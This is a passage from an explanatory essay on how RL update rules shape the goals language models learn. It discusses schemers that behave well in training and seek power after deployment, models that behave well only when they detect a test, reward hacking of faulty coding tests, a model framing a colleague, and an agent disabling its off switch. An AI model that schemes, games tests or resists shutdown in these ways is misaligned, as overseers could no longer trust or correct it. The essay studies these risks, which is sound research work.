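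Chance differences between runs make all such comparisons difficult. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments with synthetic documents, two runs of the smaller Olmo model differed only in their random seed. On a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, one misbehaved 65% of the time and the other 39%.

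## What the gap implies for the goals a model acquires

Few experiments isolate the update rule's effect on a model's tendencies, so predictions about learned goals rest mostly on argument. The most common argument has three steps:

1. A model with goal G would score better on the training objective than a model without it.
2. Training favors whatever scores better.
3. Training therefore tends to produce models with G.

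If raters prefer reassuring answers, for instance, a chatbot that aims to reassure people will score higher than one that aims to inform them, so training should tend to produce a chatbot that aims to reassure. This reasoning is often sound, but it can fail in several ways when the update differs from the written loss.

The objective in step 1 has to be the effective objective. In the worked example, where a forecast changes the odds of the event it predicts, inaccurate forecasts have the lowest written loss, but training leads to the accurate forecast if the update treats the event's chance as fixed.

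The update also has to be able to reach G. Policy gradient methods learn only from responses that the model samples. Suppose pursuing G requires a kind of response that the model currently gives once in a million attempts. A run with 300 steps, 100 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt samples 480,000 responses, so there is a 62% chance that it never samples that kind.

Even if a model could learn a goal, training favors that goal only if it has an advantage that appears in the gradient. When every CoinRun training level had its coin at the right end, the gradient did not favor getting the coin over reaching the right end, or vice versa. An advantage can also appear in the written loss but not in the gradient. When the loss includes the k1 estimator of KL divergence, a model that stays close to the reference policy has a lower written loss on average, but the average gradient of the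 k1 term is zero.

The argument can also miss changes. Clipping can push the model in a consistent direction even when no goal scores better than any other, a case where the argument implies that training will favor none of them.

### Where the gap fits in inner and outer alignment

Much of the discussion of learned goals uses terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In their terms, the base objective is the objective that training selects for. A trained model may itself search for ways to achieve an objective, which they call the mesa-objective. Hubinger discussed how the two could differ and what would happen if they did on the podcast AXRP (2021).

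The paper divides the alignment problem into outer alignment, where the specified loss matches what the designers intend, and inner alignment, where the mesa-objective matches the specified loss. Neither definition includes the update rule. Suppose a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient comes to aim for accuracy. It could get a lower loss by influencing events, so under the paper's definition its inner alignment has failed, even though it learned the objective that the updates reinforced.

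It is clearer to compare the written loss with the effective objective, and then separately compare the effective objective with the learned goal. A calculation can often settle the first comparison, but the second usually takes experiments. If the update has no effective objective, one can still compare the model's behavior with the resting points of training.

Hubinger later redefined both terms using "training stories". A training story consists of a training goal, which describes the model one hopes to get, and a training rationale, which explains why training will produce it. This version handles the gap better because the training rationale has to take the update rule into account.

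Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects the division altogether in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Turner argues against first developing an objective that captures what people want and then training a system to care only about that objective. Such a system has a reason to look for errors in the scoring, so the objective would have to be free of any error that a very capable system could find. Turner knows of no such objective for any real-world task.

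### Does reward become the model's goal?

Turner had already questioned the inference from reward to goals in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce such agents.

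Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behavior. But its training has strengthened computations about trash, not about the button, so the robot has no particular reason to press the button. It may even avoid doing so, because a press could make it care less about trash.

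Training that selects for something does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues it. Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

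Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to keep trying every action. Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

Turner restricts the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, and says that the choice of algorithm may affect whether an agent comes to value reward. He also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model, which is an important exception today. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards and reinforcement learning, so the model may already produce reasoning about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

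Turner also claims that a reward or loss is a tool for shaping a network and need not describe what the designers want. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it just for lifting its front paws.

On this view, one should ask what each update does to the network. Turner therefore distinguishes the loss as a mathematical function from the loss as a computation a machine carries out. The distinction matters because, with stop-gradients, two programs can compute the same loss values but make opposite updates. Turner also separates both from the ideas that a loss represents a goal and that an agent cares about having a low loss.

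Critics reply that if one model has a lower loss than another, this is a strong, mechanistic reason to expect gradient descent to find it. Rewards are rarely perfect. When the reward doesn't match the task, a model that understands its situation and aims for reward will earn more reward than one that aims to do the task, and training will favor it. The critics accept that gradient descent doesn't always find the best model, but they think anyone who expects it to miss a particular better model should say which flaw in the method will cause this.

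The examples in the earlier sections are flaws of this kind, and one can often calculate their effects. They support Turner's point that a low loss affects training only through the updates. When a stop-gradient reverses descent, the fact that a point minimizes the loss is no reason to expect the parameters to end there.

The gap between the effective objective and the written loss gives little support to the prediction that models won't pursue reward. Suppose a coding test is wrong, so that only an incorrect program passes. If the model samples both correct and incorrect programs, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO will usually make the incorrect one more likely. Clipping and normalization change the size of the effect but don't remove the incentive.

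Turner reports that Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has compared the two ways of thinking to theories in physics. "Training finds low loss" is like Newtonian mechanics, easy to use and usually accurate enough, while following the updates is like quantum mechanics, more faithful but harder. The comparison seems fair, as long as one checks for cases where the simpler theory fails.

### Selection and priors

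*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses the cognitive pattern as its basic unit, meaning a computation inside a model that affects its actions. Selection makes a pattern more influential if the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. The outcome also depends on implicit priors, the paper's term for everything other than selection that makes some patterns more likely than others.

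They take the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motivation would do as well as possible in this training:

- **Fitness-seekers** aim for reward, for being deployed with their motivations intact, or for something closely tied to these.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal and behave well in training because deployment will help them achieve it.
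- **Kludges** combine many narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together earn the highest reward.

All three can behave identically during training, so which one emerges depends on the priors rather than the reward. They can differ greatly afterwards. A schemer is likely to seek power once deployed, whereas a kludge may go on behaving as it did in training. Mallen and Shlegeris say that scheming is more likely because many different long-term goals would lead to it, but that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do may make it less likely. They expect current models to stay fairly close to their pretraining because reinforcement learning never explores many of the behaviors that would earn more reward.

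A small calculation shows how selection and priors interact. Suppose a model's behavior comes from one of two tendencies, which earn the same reward in 98% of episodes. In the other 2%, the second tendency earns 1 and the first earns 0. Let x = σ(θ) be the probability that the second tendency is in control. The average policy gradient in θ is

0.02x(1 − x)

After 300 steps of size 1, x rises from 50% to about 79%, but if it starts at 1%, it rises only to 1.06%. Going from 1% to 50% would take about 5,400 steps. The critics are therefore right that even a slight advantage wins eventually, but in a training run of ordinary length, the starting point can matter more.

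The original model assumes an idealized policy gradient. Mallen and Shlegeris list quirks of reinforcement learning algorithms among the selection pressures it leaves out, and they say standard implementations add complexity without changing the overall account. This is probably true of most training runs, but not all. In one task from Nota and Thomas, an ordinary implementation shortcut made the policy gradient strengthen the worse action until the policy always chose it. The model can cover such cases if one replaces "reward" with whatever the update strengthens.

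Selection can also change a model's beliefs instead of its motivations. Suppose a model that wants to help loses reward because it won't hard-code an answer to pass a faulty test. Training might make the model care about passing tests, or it might convince the model that its developers want hard-coded answers. The two resulting models would behave the same until the developers clearly said they didn't want hard-coded answers.

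Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model works poorly if training is strongly path-dependent. For example, an AI penalized early in training for crude cheating might never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Their main analysis also leaves out the possibility that AI systems reflect on their own values or pass ideas to each other through shared memory. Such processes could produce motivations quite different from those that training selected.

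### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) gives more weight to the starting point. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a response to a prompt should then make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

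One version of the idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the Assistant is helpful and a 1% chance that it is malicious. Asked for ordinary code, a helpful character writes insecure code 0.1% of the time and a malicious one 10% of the time. A single example of insecure code then raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to about 50%. If the prompt asks for insecure code, a helpful character writes it 90% of the time and a malicious one 95% of the time, so the same example raises the probability only to about 1.1%. Marks and colleagues explain both emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting this way.

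In this account, the goals a model acquires depend less on the loss than on the content of the responses that training makes more likely. The update rule still determines which responses those are and how much each one counts. GRPO, for example, gives more weight to rare successes than the plain policy gradient does, so it would also give more weight to whatever traits of the character those successes are evidence of.

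Marks and colleagues consider the strictly Bayesian version too strong, and they are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior without pretraining, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. Training might also add a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If training rewards user engagement, this mechanism could choose whichever character holds a user's attention, even if no character has that aim. A bias in the update rule could also operate outside any character. For instance, dividing by length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, whichever character seems to be writing them.

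In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a task the model likes and tails one it dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, so the Assistant's preferences appeared in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Later training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's own replies, though Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how complete their account is.

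They are unsure whether characters from pretraining will explain less of a model's behavior as reinforcement learning grows. More training gives a model more opportunity to learn new behavior, but they did not find that this explanation became less useful during 2025, when reinforcement learning expanded a great deal.

### Predictions for three cases

The positions differ most clearly in cases where the written loss is a poor guide. Each entry in this table is an inference from a position's general claims:

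| Basis of prediction | Random rewards | KL term with zero average gradient | Forecaster trained with a stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written loss or reward | No consistent change | Model stays near the original | Makes events predictable |
| Individual updates (Turner) | Whatever the updates strengthen | No restraint, only noise | Strengthens computations that give accurate forecasts |
| Selection and priors | Priors decide, unless the algorithm favors something | As if the term were absent | Gains nothing from influencing events |
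| Pretrained characters | Much the same character | Depends on what the rewarded responses suggest | Resembles a careful, honest forecaster |

The first row is wrong about the random-reward experiments with clipping, in which the models' choices became more concentrated. The other three rows are consistent with this change, but predicting its direction from them requires a calculation like the one for PPO's clip limits.

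The character account also predicts that training on random rewards should not consistently shift a model's values, because the reinforced responses are the model's own, picked by chance, and contain no systematic evidence for a different character. Researchers could test this by measuring a model's values before and after such training, across many seeds. A consistent shift would be hard to attribute to the reward or to the content of the responses, so the update rule would be the likely cause.

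The written loss can badly mislead developers about the effect of the KL term. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the best policy under the penalty gives the good response 45% of the time. With k1 in the loss, continued training moves that probability towards 100%. If the "good" response exploits a flaw in the scoring model, a developer who relies on the formula will wrongly expect the penalty to limit the exploitation. Under the character account, a missing penalty may do little harm if the rewarded responses suit a well-behaved character.

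The stop-gradient removes a reason for the forecaster to learn manipulation, but it does not rule out a goal that would lead to manipulation. If the model starts to manipulate events during training, the update pushes its forecasts back towards accuracy. But where forecasts have no influence, a model that reports its honest estimate and a model whose goal is low error may give the same forecasts. If training includes only such cases, the two could behave differently after deployment. In the bank example, the model whose goal is low error would have a reason to forecast that a run is certain.

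### When small biases matter

Many different goals are usually compatible with the same reward. In the experiments on tendencies, the starting model, the instructions and the length of training often had large effects, while the clearest effects of the update rule appeared in small artificial environments. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that details such as how GRPO weights a response make little difference to a model's goals.

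However, small biases can have a large effect where the reward doesn't depend on the tendency they favor. Let θ be the log-odds of some tendency, starting at 0, and suppose the update rule adds 0.001 to θ at every step. If the reward opposes the tendency and removes a tenth of θ at each step, θ settles at 0.01 and the tendency's probability stays near 50%. If the reward doesn't depend on the tendency, θ reaches 5 after 5,000 steps, and the probability is 99.3%.

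Between these extremes, a KL penalty that removed a thousandth of θ at each step would hold θ at 1, or 73%. Using k1 in the loss would provide no such pull, so one gap can remove the protection against another. Random noise would not stop the drift either. If the noise in a single step is 100 times the size of the bias, the accumulated bias overtakes the typical accumulated noise after about 10,000 steps.

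Real biases are seldom this constant. The effect of clipping depends on the current probabilities, and different prompts can push shared parameters in opposite directions. To shape a model's goals, a bias also has to concern something that could be a goal. Dividing by length can make wrong answers longer, and PPO's upper clip limit reduces the variety of outputs, but neither directly favors any outcome in the world. Reduced variety mostly strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, so the starting model matters even more.

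The gaps most relevant to a model's goals determine which consequences of an action the update takes into account. They include the stop-gradient on an event's probability, the choice of discount factor and the way an algorithm records a supervisor's interruptions. These choices determine whether training rewards a model for influencing people, supervisors or future data. In the experiments on modified actions, the choice of algorithm alone determined whether an agent disabled its off switch.

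### Selection among finished models

Developers usually train several versions of a model, test them, and deploy the one they like best. This selection process is an outer loop like the population-based training that restored hidden incentives, except that no formula describes it. They may consider benchmark scores, safety tests, users' reactions and their own impressions.

The outer loop selects among whole models, so its selection reflects effects that the gradient leaves out. If a company keeps the forecaster with the lowest error on real events, it may select one that manipulates those events, even if every training run used a stop-gradient. A KL term with zero gradient can also affect selection. If developers discard runs with high reported KL, they favor models that stayed near the original, even though the KL term did not keep them there.

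Keeping one model out of 16 in a single round of selection can make a property at most 16 times as likely, so a goal that appears in one run out of 1,000 would appear in at most 1.6% of the chosen models. Repeated rounds can have a larger effect if each new model builds on the previously chosen one or learns from its outputs.

Mallen and Shlegeris think that earlier discussions gave this process too little attention. It is useful because it often opposes the incentives in training. In what they call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts and so reveals itself, while a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse.

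Suppose, for example, that 90% of candidate models have the intended motivations, 8% are reward-seekers and 2% are schemers, and that they pass a test 95%, 20% and 90% of the time, respectively. If only models that pass three independent tests are kept, reward-seekers make up less than 0.1% of the remaining models, while schemers still make up about 1.9%. The tests make the average model safer, but nearly all the remaining misaligned models are schemers. How serious this is depends on how common schemers are to begin with, which nobody knows, and on whether developers have tests that schemers often fail.

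Developers can also train against their own tests without meaning to. If they keep adjusting the training data until a model passes, the model may learn to behave well specifically when it detects a test. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

In the outer loop, developers select training methods as well as models. They tend to keep a method if it raises benchmark scores, whether or not its update follows the written loss. Such a method may include a stop-gradient that prevents collapse, or omit a discount weight without visible harm. Any side effect on a model's goals will persist with the method unless an evaluation detects it.
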